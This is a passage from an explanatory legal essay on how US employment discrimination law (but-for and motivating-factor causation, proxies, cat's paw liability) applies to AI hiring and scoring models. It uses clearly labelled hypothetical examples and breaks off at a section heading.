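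Courts then disagreed about whether a plaintiff needed direct evidence, such as an admission, to use the new rule. In *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously held that circumstantial evidence can be enough. Catharina Costa was the only woman among the warehouse workers and heavy equipment operators at Caesars Palace, a Las Vegas casino. After she and a male colleague fought in an elevator, the company suspended him for five days and fired her. He had a clean disciplinary record and she did not, but she offered evidence that supervisors had punished her more harshly than men for the same conduct, padded her record, and used or tolerated sexual slurs. A jury awarded her back pay and damages. The Court upheld the verdict because the statute does not mention direct evidence and circumstantial evidence is sometimes more persuasive.

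Software rarely leaves evidence like the charm school comment. A swap test is circumstantial evidence, but after *Desert Palace* a court should not reject it for that reason alone.

### Claims that require but-for cause

The motivating-factor rule covers only some discrimination claims. Jack Gross, a 54-year-old claims administration director at an insurance group, lost many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had once supervised. A jury found that his age had been a motivating factor and awarded him $46,945. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the trial judge should not have given the jury that test. The federal age discrimination statute also uses the words "because of", and Congress amended it in 1991 without adding a motivating-factor rule. A plaintiff must therefore prove that age was a but-for cause, and the burden of persuasion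 never shifts to the employer.

The Court extended this approach to retaliation, meaning punishment for complaining of discrimination, in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). It held by five votes to four that retaliation claims under Title VII require but-for cause, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the Court had driven "a wedge" between two protections that plaintiffs often invoke together. The third case, *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), concerned section 1981, an 1866 provision that forbids race discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts. A unanimous Court held that the plaintiff must show that race was a but-for cause and that this burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit, according to National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation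 Under Bostock*.

Some members of Congress have tried to reverse *Gross*, including through two bills that did not become law. The first, a 2015 Senate bill, proposed that Congress formally find that people who discriminate "do not usually admit" it and often hide their motives. The later bill, printed in *House Report 116-372*, would have let age plaintiffs use the motivating-factor rule, along with its limit on remedies.

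A plaintiff can prove but-for cause without showing that the trait was the only cause or the main one. In *Bostock*, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that Congress could have written "solely" or "primarily because of" and did not. It relied on *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), in which a company allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with young children. The women's sex and their motherhood were both necessary to the result, so the company could not defend itself by citing motherhood. An employer also could not avoid liability by treating the sexes equally badly. If it fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine, it has discriminated against both. By this reasoning, a company could not excuse a model that penalizes some women for their sex by showing that it penalizes as many men for theirs.

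### An invented example with a scoring model

In this hypothetical example, a company's model scores job applications and rejects 600 of 1,000 Black applicants because they score below 50. An expert reruns the 600 files with names that are more common among white people and changes nothing else. The score rises by two points in 540 files and stays the same in 60, and 30 applicants now reach 50. Assume for now that a court would treat the model's reliance on a name as intentional reliance on race by the company.

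| Applicants | After the name is swapped | What they can show | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Score rises by two points and reaches 50 | But-for cause | Back pay or a job, damages, legal fees |
| 510 | Score rises by two points but stays below 50 | A motivating factor only | A declaration, an order to change the practice, legal fees |
| 60 | Score does not change | Neither, on this evidence | Nothing |

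The 30 applicants can sue under both Title VII and section 1981. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, as published by the EEOC, allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination if the plaintiff cannot recover under section 1981. These damages are capped by employer size, while damages under section 1981 are not. The applicants may still have trouble proving how much they lost. If a passing score leads only to an interview, and the company hires one interviewee in ten, most of them would not have been hired anyway.

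The 510 have only the Title VII claim, and the expert's test also proves the company's same-decision defense against them. The company might argue that a two-point deduction played no part in rejecting an applicant who scored 20. Her best reply is that the statute covers "any employment practice" and the scoring is itself a practice in which the company used her race. An order to fix the model would protect later applicants, and the prospect of attorney's fees might persuade a lawyer to take the case. If the expert had instead swapped graduation dates to test for age discrimination, the 30 could still win, but the 510 would lose outright under *Gross*.

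The remaining 60 may have names that the model does not associate with race, or their files may contain a proxy, such as a college or a club, that a name swap does not change.

The outcome can also depend on who must prove what would have happened without the bias. Suppose an applicant scored 47 and failed, the company has since deleted the model, and an old audit shows that names like hers lowered scores, but not by how much. Under Title VII the company must prove that she would have failed anyway, and it may be unable to. Under section 1981 she must prove that she would have passed, so she loses because the same evidence is missing. The Supreme Court plurality in *Price Waterhouse* thought it fair for the employer to bear this risk, quoting an earlier case in which the employer "knowingly created the risk" by acting on an illegal motive. That reasoning is weaker for a company that did not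 know what its software was doing, unless it destroyed the evidence after receiving a complaint.

### When the same file gets different answers

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a language model rejects an applicant's file 60% of the time under her own name and 50% of the time under another. If the expert ran each version only 100 times, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the expert ran each version 1,000 times, her name almost certainly makes rejection more likely. But the company ran her application once, and the test leaves open whether her name caused the model to reject it that time.

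The percentages alone are not enough to work out the chance that her name made the difference. Out of 100 runs, 60 end in rejection under her own name and 50 under the other name. If the other name would have reversed 10 of the 60 rejections and changed nothing else, the chance that her name made the difference is 10 in 60, or about 17%. But if it would have reversed 50 of them and turned all 40 acceptances into rejections, the total would still be 50, and the chance would be 50 in 60, or about 83%. The first pattern seems more natural when the model produces a single word. It is less obviously right when the model writes a long chain of thought, because one different word early on can alter everything after it.

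Running the file once more does not help much, because the model would accept it 50% of the time under the other name and 40% of the time under her own. If the company had saved the random numbers that the model used, the expert could repeat the original run and change only the name. This would give a definite answer for her application, although the answer would depend partly on how the software converts random numbers into words.

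If the probability that her name caused the rejection is 17%, she cannot prove but-for cause, which requires a probability above one half, and the company can prove that it would probably have rejected her anyway. But if 1,000 applicants faced the same odds, the model would reject about 600 of them instead of 500. About 100 people would be rejected because of their names, and none of the 600 could show that she was one of them. Each could argue that her name was a motivating factor because it raised her risk of rejection. The company would answer that a factor can raise the risk of rejection without contributing to a particular rejection.

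O'Connor discussed two related rules in *Price Waterhouse*. When two people negligently fire guns and one shot hits someone, a court may require each to prove that the shot was not his. Similarly, once a group of employees has proved a general practice of discrimination, as in *Teamsters*, the employer must justify its treatment of each member. Neither rule would help the 600 if the company can show an 83% chance that it would have rejected each of them regardless. Kennedy noted that the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden could therefore decide the case if the experts cannot agree where between 17% and 83% the probability lies. The mixed-motive cases concern human decisions that nobody can repeat, so they offer little guidance on which calculation a court should accept.

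### Motive or only cause

The examples depend on the assumption that a company intends what its model does. People disagree about whether a swap test can prove that intent, and *Bostock* supports both answers.

On one view, a swap test is enough. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an employer breaks the law if it "intentionally relies in part" on an employee's sex, and restated this as whether changing the employee's sex "would have yielded a different choice by the employer". A swap test measures exactly that. The Court also said that an employer's labels and further motives are irrelevant. The 1991 provision refers to factors that motivated a "practice", which could describe a scoring system as easily as a person's decision. A model has no private purposes behind its calculation, so it is hard to say what more a plaintiff could find by looking for its motive.

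The opposing view is that the test proves only cause. *Bostock* also requires the difference in treatment to be intentional, and the employers in that case knew why they were firing people. When a manager fires an employee for being a woman, relying on her sex and intending to rely on it are the same thing, so the Court could treat the two phrases as equivalent. The two differ when a company buys a model without knowing that names affect its scores. *Gross* likewise requires age to be the "reason" that the employer decided to act. Disparate impact, a separate theory, already covers harm that nobody intended. An advocate of the first view can reply that disparate impact is for neutral practices, and that a model that lowers people's scores for having Black-sounding names is not neutral.

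The second view seems to describe current law better when the company did not know. It is much less convincing once the company has seen the results of a swap test and keeps using the model. Price Waterhouse lost at trial because it knowingly gave effect to comments based on stereotypes, even though its Policy Board had not written them.

If the test proves only cause, the 30 applicants in the first example would have to rely on disparate impact, which does not allow compensatory or punitive damages. Their statistics would also be weak. The model passes 40% of the Black applicants and would have passed 43% without the deduction. If white applicants pass at 43%, the Black pass rate is 93% of the white rate, and the EEOC's guidelines generally treat a figure below 80% as evidence of disparate impact.

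## Johnson Controls and iTutorGroup: rules that use a protected trait or a stand-in for it

When a company's rule names a protected trait, courts can avoid deciding what the company intended. A rule that women pay more, or that nobody over 60 gets an interview, is disparate treatment on its face. The plaintiff does not have to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext, and proving that the reason was sincere does little to help the employer.

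### Accurate averages and protective aims

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, the employer in *Manhart*, had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Because women live longer on average, it deducted 14.84% more for pension contributions from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's.

The Department argued that it had based the charge on longevity, not sex. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that many things affect how long a person lives and that the Department had considered only sex. The Department also argued that men would subsidize women if everyone paid the same. The Court answered that group insurance always involves such subsidies, since healthy members pay for sick ones, and that under Title VII a real difference in cost does not excuse a discriminatory charge. The Department's good faith did help it avoid paying refunds. The Court refused to order refunds of past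 contributions, partly because careful pension administrators could have believed the practice was lawful.

A company is in a similar position if it gives a model each applicant's sex and lets it learn that women on average leave sooner. Under *Bostock*, sex need only be one but-for cause of the result, so it doesn't help the company that its model also uses 50 other facts, whereas the Department considered only sex. The accuracy of the prediction is no defense either.

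Johnson Controls made batteries, which exposed its workers to lead. From 1977 it warned women that lead could harm a fetus, but let them decide whether to work with it. In 1982, after several employees had become pregnant with high levels of lead in their blood, it barred all women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. Mary Craig had herself sterilized to keep her job. Donald Penney asked for leave to lower his lead level because he wanted to become a father, and the company refused.

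The lower courts treated the policy as neutral because its purpose seemed kind, and ruled for the company. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. The majority held that "the explicit terms of the discrimination" matter, not the employer's reason for discriminating. The policy applied only to women, despite evidence that lead also damages men's reproductive systems.

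The one remaining defense was that of a "bona fide occupational qualification". Title VII allows an employer to use sex, religion or national origin, but not race, when the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it. The majority read this exception narrowly, holding that the requirement must concern a person's ability to do the job and relate to the essence of the business. An earlier case had allowed a state to hire only men as guards in close contact with inmates at maximum-security men's prisons, because the Court thought attacks on female guards would endanger others. Fertile women, by contrast, made batteries as well as anyone else. Three justices would have given employers more room to rely on safety.

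These cases matter for language models because employers give the models written instructions. Suppose the warehouse company tells its model to prefer men for night shifts because the car park is unsafe for women. That instruction is an explicit rule, much like the 1982 policy. A court would not need to ask why the model rejected a woman, and it would make no difference if the model generated a polite explanation about leadership experience.

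### The age limits in iTutorGroup's software

Wendy Pincus applied in early 2020 to iTutorGroup, three linked companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. She gave her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. She then ran what was in effect a swap test, without any access to the software. About a day later, she reapplied with the same information but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview, according to HR Dive's account of the complaint.

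Pincus complained to the EEOC, which sued in May 2022 under the federal age discrimination statute. The agency alleged that the companies had programmed their software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. The EEOC (2023) announced that the companies had agreed to pay those applicants $365,000, which is less than $1,825 each on average. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) also forbids the companies from screening tutors by age or sex, or asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. By the time of the decree, the companies had stopped hiring tutors in the United States.

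Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, points out that the iTutorGroup software asked for a date of birth and applied a fixed rule. Many news reports nevertheless called the case the EEOC's first about discrimination by artificial intelligence. If the allegations were true, somebody at the companies chose the age limits and the software applied them, so the case resembles *Johnson Controls* more than a dispute about a learned model. If a model were instead given applicants' birth dates and learned to score older people lower, nobody would have written an age limit. A plaintiff could argue that a deduction for age is an explicit term of the formula whoever or whatever put it there. That argument seems right, but none of these cases decided the question.

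The *iTutorGroup* settlement does not help her either, because the judge never decided a disputed legal question and so set no precedent. The companies denied the allegations. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.*, they argued that their tutors were independent contractors, whom the age statute does not protect, and the two sides planned to investigate that issue first. They settled before anyone resolved it. The parties agreed that the judge could approve the deal without making findings of fact or law, and that the deal was not an admission of wrongdoing. The EEOC can enforce the decree against these companies, but the next rejected applicant cannot cite it as authority that an age limit in software is illegal. Even if the case had gone to trial, the judge's rulings would not have bound other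 courts.

### Neutral facts that stand in for a trait

In *Manhart*, the employer used sex to predict lifespan, a neutral fact. When an employer instead uses a proxy, meaning a neutral fact that predicts a protected trait, motive matters again.

Hazen Paper Company fired its technical director, Walter Biggins, in 1986. He was 62 and apparently a few weeks short of the ten years' service he needed to secure his pension. The company said it fired him for doing business with its competitors. A jury found age discrimination, and the appeals court upheld the verdict, relying heavily on evidence that the company wanted to avoid paying the pension.

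In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It held that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", even though older employees tend to have served longer, because someone under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company and someone of 60 may have just been hired. An employer that fires a man because his pension is about to vest is acting on an accurate judgment of his pension status and need not believe anything about older people. This violates a separate pension law, but does not by itself violate the age statute. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the other evidence.

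The Court left open the possibility that an employer discriminates by age if it singles out people with a certain pension status because it assumes they are older. The same criterion can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why the employer chose it.

*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) shows how demanding that inquiry is. Massachusetts considered qualified veterans for state civil service jobs ahead of everyone else, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee, did well in the examinations but repeatedly lost jobs to veterans with lower scores. The Supreme Court upheld the preference, which also disadvantaged many men who had never served. The legislators must have known that it would hurt women, but Feeney had to show that they chose it at least partly "because of" that effect, and not merely "in spite of" it.

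People rarely write down that they chose a neutral rule to harm a particular group, so courts usually consult the list of evidence in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb, where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black in 1970, had refused to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing that would probably have brought in more Black residents. The suburb won, largely because it had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 and had followed its normal procedures. The left column below gives the Court's list, and the right column suggests what a plaintiff might look for if the rule were a model.

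| Evidence about a neutral rule | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Whether it affects one group more heavily | Pass rates by race, before and after the company adopted the model |
| The historical background | Earlier complaints, or training data from a period of known discrimination |
| The events leading up to the decision | The company added postcodes soon after it began hiring more Black applicants |
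| Departures from the usual procedure | It skipped a bias test that it normally runs |
| Departures from the usual criteria | It kept an input that did not make the model more accurate |
| Statements and records from the time | Emails, design notes and written instructions to the model |

*Feeney* and *Arlington Heights* interpret the Constitution, which restricts governments, not private employers. But courts also use the reasoning in these cases to decide intentional discrimination claims under civil rights statutes.

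### A model that works out race from other data

Proxies are hard to keep out of a model, as Amazon found when it built a tool to score résumés. Amazon trained the tool on ten years of its employees' résumés, mostly from men. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, recounts that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" or the names of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected this but could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways, so it abandoned the project.

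Whether such a model uses the trait or only something correlated with it depends on why the proxy improves its predictions. Suppose a company trains a model on managers' ratings of 2,000 employees and gives it their postcodes but not their race. Half the employees live in North, where 80% of them are white and 20% are Black. The other half live in South, where the proportions are reversed. Managers rated 56% of the North employees and 44% of the South employees "good", so the model gives applicants from North extra points. Two different histories could produce these figures.

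| Share rated "good" | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 56% | 44% |
| **If managers rated Black employees lower** | | |
| White employees | 60% | 60% |
| Black employees | 40% | 40% |
| **If South employees had a worse commute** | | |
| White employees | 56% | 44% |
| Black employees | 56% | 44% |

If managers were biased, the postcode predicts ratings only because it correlates with race, so it predicts nothing among employees of the same race. If the commute was the cause, the postcode predicts ratings equally well within each race, and its correlation with race is incidental. The model's formula is the same in both cases. The company needs data on race to tell them apart, so removing that data can make bias harder to find. In real data, both causes will often be present.

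Statistically, the model can fairly be said to use race in the first case and not in the second, but that does not settle the legal question. A white applicant from South loses as many points as her Black neighbor, just as men without military service lost out in *Feeney*. A test that swapped applicants' names would find no difference. The possibility left open in *Hazen Paper* requires an employer to act on an assumed link between the proxy and the trait, and nobody at this company assumed one. On a strict reading, then, even the first case is not disparate treatment as long as the company does not know that the model is using postcode as a stand-in for race.

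Once the company finds out, *Feeney* still protects it if it keeps the postcode only in spite of the effect on Black applicants. But the company would need a believable reason to keep it, such as the commute. If the company's own check shows that the postcode predicts nothing once race is taken into account, it has no such reason, and a court could infer that it kept the postcode because of its link with race.

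The inference also gets easier as the proxy comes closer to the trait. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Supreme Court said that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". Taking points off for the word "women's" is close to taking points off for being a woman. A model may identify race almost as reliably by combining a college, a postcode and a few hobbies, none of which looks suspicious alone. But the yarmulke example supports the inference because it is hard to imagine an innocent reason for the tax. A training process can arrive at an equally precise proxy merely by reducing the model's errors, without anyone noticing.

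### Can existing law reach learned proxies?

The law professor Keith Swisher argues in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (Stanford Law Review Online, 2026) that it mostly cannot. He calls the rules on intent "essentially useless" here because a statistical process has no intent. His examples include Derek Mobley's suit against the software company Workday, in which the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. He thinks disparate impact rules work better, but a plaintiff may be unable to identify which of a hundred inputs caused the disparity. Even if she can, the employer can reply that the input, such as the postcode, is a legitimate predictor.

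Swisher proposes measuring how much a model's output reveals about race using mutual information, which expresses in bits how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally large groups and two possible results, the measure runs from 0 bits, when the result reveals nothing about race, to 1 bit, when race can be determined from the result. In his example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Recommended white applicants make up 0.40 of the total, but would make up 0.25 if race and recommendation were unrelated. The calculation multiplies 0.40 by the base-2 logarithm of 0.40/0.25, does the same for the other three combinations of race and result, and adds the four answers to get about 0.278 bits. If lawmakers set a ceiling of 0.1 bits, a figure Swisher offers as an illustration, the law would presume that this model discriminates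 by proxy.

The example does not show that a new test is necessary, because the EEOC's guidelines would already flag the model. Black applicants succeed at a quarter of the white applicants' rate, far below the 80% that the guidelines use as a warning sign. The illustrative ceiling would be more lenient than those guidelines. A model that recommended 50% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants would have a ratio of 40%, but it would score only about 0.07 bits, which is under the ceiling. In the previous section's invented example, replacing Black applicants' names raised 540 of 600 scores, yet pass rates of 43% and 40% in equally large groups come to less than 0.001 bits. A lower ceiling would catch more models, but no ceiling could distinguish the biased ratings from the bad commute, because the model's output is the same in both. Swisher would accept that result, since he thinks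 whether a decision maker "used" a trait is the wrong question. His test is a form of disparate impact, and it does not solve the problem of intent.

The best reply to Swisher's argument about intent is that courts can examine the people who build and choose models. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a California Law Review article that does not respond to Swisher directly, supports this reply. It accepts that computers have no intentions in the legal sense, but describes model building as a series of human choices about data, inputs and what to predict. There is usually no single correct model, and models that perform equally well may give different answers about the same person. If a company had two equally accurate models and picked the one that rejected more Black applicants, a court could use the *Arlington Heights* list to examine why. Swisher accepts that the people who develop or deploy a system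 may have discriminatory intent.

His point about the hundred inputs also has an answer, since Title VII already allows a plaintiff to challenge a whole decision-making process when she cannot separate its parts. But disparate impact cases are hard to win. Páez cites research on selected years between 1983 and 2002, in which plaintiffs succeeded in about 25% of disparate impact decisions in trial courts and 19% on appeal.

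The reply about human choices works when the choices left a record, but it does little for someone rejected by a company that bought a model, never tested it and did not know the model had learned a proxy. Swisher is right that the law of intent does not cover the harm in that case. Páez suggests treating such a company as negligent, but a plaintiff would then have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult with an opaque model.

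A court may consider these arguments in *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025. According to Swisher, the complaint alleges that the company's hiring software screened out Black applicants by using colleges, employment history and zip codes. It brings claims under Title VII and section 1981, and the section 1981 claim requires proof of intent.

### The Montgomery County admissions case

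On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland. About a decade ago, the school district began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' current schools, and the share of places going to Asian American students fell. Parents sued in 2020. Under a later version of the policy, students with high enough test scores enter a lottery, but those from more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores to enter. The parents say the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans, while the district calls the policy "a colorblind lottery" (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026).

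The lower courts dismissed the case without deciding why the district had adopted the policy. The Fourth Circuit held that the policy had not harmed Asian Americans, because they still made up a larger share of admitted students than of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a plaintiff who challenges a neutral policy as intentional discrimination must show that kind of harm to the group. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the Fourth Circuit's approach would allow deliberate discrimination against successful minorities. His wife represented the plaintiffs in an earlier case on the same issue, which the Court declined to hear in 2024.

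The baseline a court uses to measure harm can decide a case. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants and wins 60% of the places. Officials then adopt a formula to reduce that share, and it falls to 42%. The group has lost almost a third of its places. But if the court compares the group's share of places with its share of applicants, the group has suffered no harm, and its claim fails even if the officials' emails admit their purpose.

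If the parents win, their lawsuit can continue, but they will still have to prove that the district acted because of race. A win would also make records of how officials chose among models more important. A public university that tested five admissions models and picked one because it admitted fewer Asian American students could face a claim even if they remained overrepresented. An agency that dropped postcodes from a model to help Black applicants could also face a claim, since its records would show that it had considered race. A broad ruling for the parents could weaken the argument in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that removing an unfair obstacle is not discrimination against anybody.

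If the district wins, a public body could defeat some claims at the outset by showing that the group received at least its share of places. Developers can check that figure before they release a model and adjust the model until the group gets its share. The parents' lawyers make a similar objection, that a government could "set specific racial targets, hit them" and never have to answer questions about its intent. Private employers could not count on the same protection, because Title VII protects individuals. In *Manhart*, the Department lost even though women as a group got back in longer pensions what they had paid in higher contributions.

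## Staub v. Proctor Hospital: honest managers who act on biased advice

Johnson Controls wrote and applied its own rule. In many workplaces, though, one person supplies the information and another makes the decision, and sometimes only the first is biased. The leading case on this problem is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub worked at the hospital as an angiography technician, helping to take images of patients' blood vessels. He also served in the Army Reserve, which took him away one weekend a month and for two to three weeks of training a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, gave him extra shifts without notice to make up for the times colleagues had covered for him, and asked a co-worker to help her "get rid of him". Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called Staub's military duties a waste of taxpayers' money.

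In January 2004, Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area when he had no patients. Staub said that no rule prohibited this and that he had not done it. The warning ordered him to report to Mulally or Korenchuk whenever he finished his cases. In April, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without informing a supervisor. Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail. Buck read Staub's personnel file and fired him for ignoring the warning. He filed a grievance, claiming that Mulally had invented the original charge out of hostility to his service. Buck stood by her decision without asking Mulally about the claim.

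Staub sued under a federal statute that protects members of the armed forces and, like Title VII, uses a motivating-factor rule. He did not claim that Buck was hostile to the military. Lawyers call a claim like his, that an unbiased manager acted on biased advice, a cat's paw case. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire, then takes the chestnuts after the cat burns its paws. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but the Seventh Circuit reversed because Buck had not relied wholly on the two supervisors.

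### What the plaintiff must prove

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, and five of them joined Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion. Under that opinion, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to an employee's military service, intending to cause a dismissal or some other adverse action, and the act is a proximate cause of that action. Proximate cause excludes links that are "remote" or "purely contingent".

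The Court took its definition of intent from tort law. People intend a result if they want it or believe it is substantially certain to follow. It isn't enough that the result was foreseeable. Staub had good evidence of intent, since Mulally had said she wanted him gone, and Korenchuk knew this when he reported Staub to the officer who could fire him.

Staub asked for a broader rule, under which a court could combine one employee's bias with another employee's decision even if the biased employee never meant to get anyone fired. The Court refused. It accepted that bias might be a "causal factor" in such a case, but thought it "a considerable stretch" to call it a motivating one. The hospital wanted a narrower rule under which only Buck's motives counted. The Court rejected that too, because an employer could then protect itself from liability by keeping a personnel officer away from the supervisors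 and having her review the files they had written.

Courts have since applied the rule to other discrimination laws. The Sixth Circuit, for example, has used it in various discrimination cases, according to Littler's *Sixth Circuit Extends Cat's Paw Liability Theory to FMLA Retaliation Claims*.

### When an independent review breaks the chain

The hospital also argued that Buck's own review should protect it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because a decision can have several proximate causes, and Buck's use of judgment did not prevent the supervisors' actions from being among them. An investigation protects the employer only if the employer proves that it led to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased act. For example, the hospital could have fired Staub for falsifying patient records if Buck had discovered that he was doing so. If the investigator takes the biased report into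 account, the report may remain a cause unless she establishes that the dismissal was entirely justified without it. If she relies on the biased supervisor for her facts, the employer has in effect delegated the fact-finding to him, so asking Korenchuk to repeat his accusation would not have protected the hospital.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed only with the result. He read "motivating factor" to mean a motive held by the person who makes the decision. An officer who rubber-stamps a recommendation has handed the decision to whoever made the recommendation, so that person's motive counts. But Alito would have protected an employer whose officer investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to doubt the report.

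### The honest-belief rule

Staub might well have lost if he had needed to prove that Buck's stated reason was a pretext, because she apparently believed it. Under the honest-belief rule, a mistaken reason is not a pretext if the employer sincerely believed it. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Weigh 'Honest Belief' Rule for Bias Claims* (2020) gives the example of an employer that fires someone for too many absences when the records show perfect attendance.

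Courts disagree about how carefully an employer must check its facts. In the Seventh Circuit, the employer's reason can be "mistaken, foolish, trivial, or baseless" as long as the employer honestly believes it, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Clarifies Honest Belief Standard*. The Seventh Circuit applied this rule in *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), in which an executive assistant sued an employer that had decided she fraudulently accepted disability benefits after knee surgery.

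The Sixth Circuit has demanded more since *Smith v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), requiring the employer to show that it reasonably relied on the particular facts it had at the time. The investigation need not be perfect, but the decision must be "reasonably informed and considered", according to a passage quoted by the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2015). The Sixth Circuit noted in a later disability case that the rule does not protect errors that are "too obvious to be unintentional".

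An Airgas employee who tested positive for marijuana told the company that the result might be a false positive caused by the legal hemp he was taking for pain and nausea during cancer treatment. The company fired him and investigated afterwards. Hapner Law's *Sixth Circuit Rejects Employer's Honest Belief Defense Where It Did Not Investigate* (2024) reports that the court unanimously sent his case back because the company had not made an informed decision.

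Sperino, who also criticizes the pretext test, told Bloomberg Law that the honest-belief rule seems to conflict with *Hicks* and *Reeves*, which let a jury infer discrimination from an explanation it does not believe. Juries also normally decide questions such as whether a manager is sincere. The defense lawyer Spencer Silverglate replied that the courts could not cope if every plaintiff got a jury trial. Judge Richard Posner, who had brought the term "cat's paw" into employment law in 1990, attacked the honest-belief rule in 2015, and Robert Kearney predicted its end in *Death of a Rule* (2016). In 2020, Kearney told Bloomberg Law that the rule was still in use.

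The honest-belief rule and *Staub* conflict when a sincere manager relies on a biased colleague. In *Gloria Marshall v. Rawlings Co* (2017), the Sixth Circuit resolved the conflict in favor of the plaintiff, an analyst who said the company had punished her for taking medical leave. According to Casemine's *Affirmation of Cat's Paw Theory in FMLA Retaliation Claims*, the majority held that the decision maker's sincere belief does not cancel the influence of biased supervisors. That seems right, since a cat's paw claim assumes the decision maker was honest.

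A manager who trusts a score is usually sincere too. In the Seventh Circuit, that may be enough to defeat a claim of pretext. In the Sixth, the company would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on the score, and a bare score contains few particular facts about the applicant. The Airgas case suggests that ignoring a specific complaint about the tool would be risky. But most applicants learn about a score only after the company has rejected them, if at all, so they can't dispute it in time.

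### A scoring tool in the supervisor's place

In a cat's paw case about software, the tool takes Mulally's place. Suppose the warehouse company's model lowers the applicant's score because of her first name, and a manager who doesn't know this sees the score and rejects her. Causation is the easiest part of her case to prove, because the company bought the score to guide the manager, so his reliance on it was direct and foreseeable. The other two conditions concern a state of mind, which the law does not attribute to software, so she has to find a person who was biased and intended women to be rejected.

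The strongest candidate for Mulally's role is a developer on the company's staff who deliberately built the model to mark women down. Mulally wanted to get rid of one particular man. The developer has never heard of the applicant, but he meant the model to reject women, and she is one. *Staub* left open whether a company is liable for the bias of an employee who is not a supervisor. The developer still resembles Mulally more than an ordinary co-worker does, because the company authorized him to decide how it would judge applicants. If he works for an outside vendor, the plaintiff must also show that the vendor was acting as the company's agent. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that screening vendors are agents even though employers cannot inspect their decision rules.

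A developer who discovered the bias and released the tool anyway is a harder case. In a hypothetical example, his tests show that the model rejects two in every 100 women because of their first names. If 10,000 women apply, it will reject about 200 of them for that reason. He can't know which ones, but he can be practically certain it will happen, which fits the definition of intent in *Staub*. But if he released the tool to meet a deadline, he acted in spite of the harm to women, not because of it, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Feeney*. On a strict reading, the plaintiff has then proved the second condition, intent, but not the first, motive.

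She could argue that a deduction for women's names is an explicit rule about sex, as in *Johnson Controls*, so motive doesn't matter. Or she could show that the developer refused to use a cheap fix, and a jury might infer that he wanted the result. Her position is much weaker if he had only heard that language models are often biased, because he could then have foreseen the harm but had no reason to be certain of it.

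If the developer did not know, the claim fails on both motive and intent. It is easy to see how a developer might not know. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small language models that anyone can download. The models recommended jobs less strongly to female candidates when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words about cooperation partly reversed this effect. A developer who tested a tool on only one kind of advertisement could miss it.

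The plaintiff might look further back for someone with a biased motive. If the model learned from managers who had marked down women returning from childcare, those managers acted out of bias, but they meant to hurt their own staff, not someone who applied years later. *Discrimination by Algorithm* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2023) discusses companies that feed customer ratings into software that makes employment decisions. A racist customer who gives a driver one star may well want the company to fire the driver, but the customer is not the company's agent.

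*Staub* therefore gives companies a reason not to test their software, because a developer who never runs a swap test is never substantially certain that the software discriminates. Disparate impact law gives them a reason to test, though it is now enforced mainly through private lawsuits.

### What people do with biased recommendations

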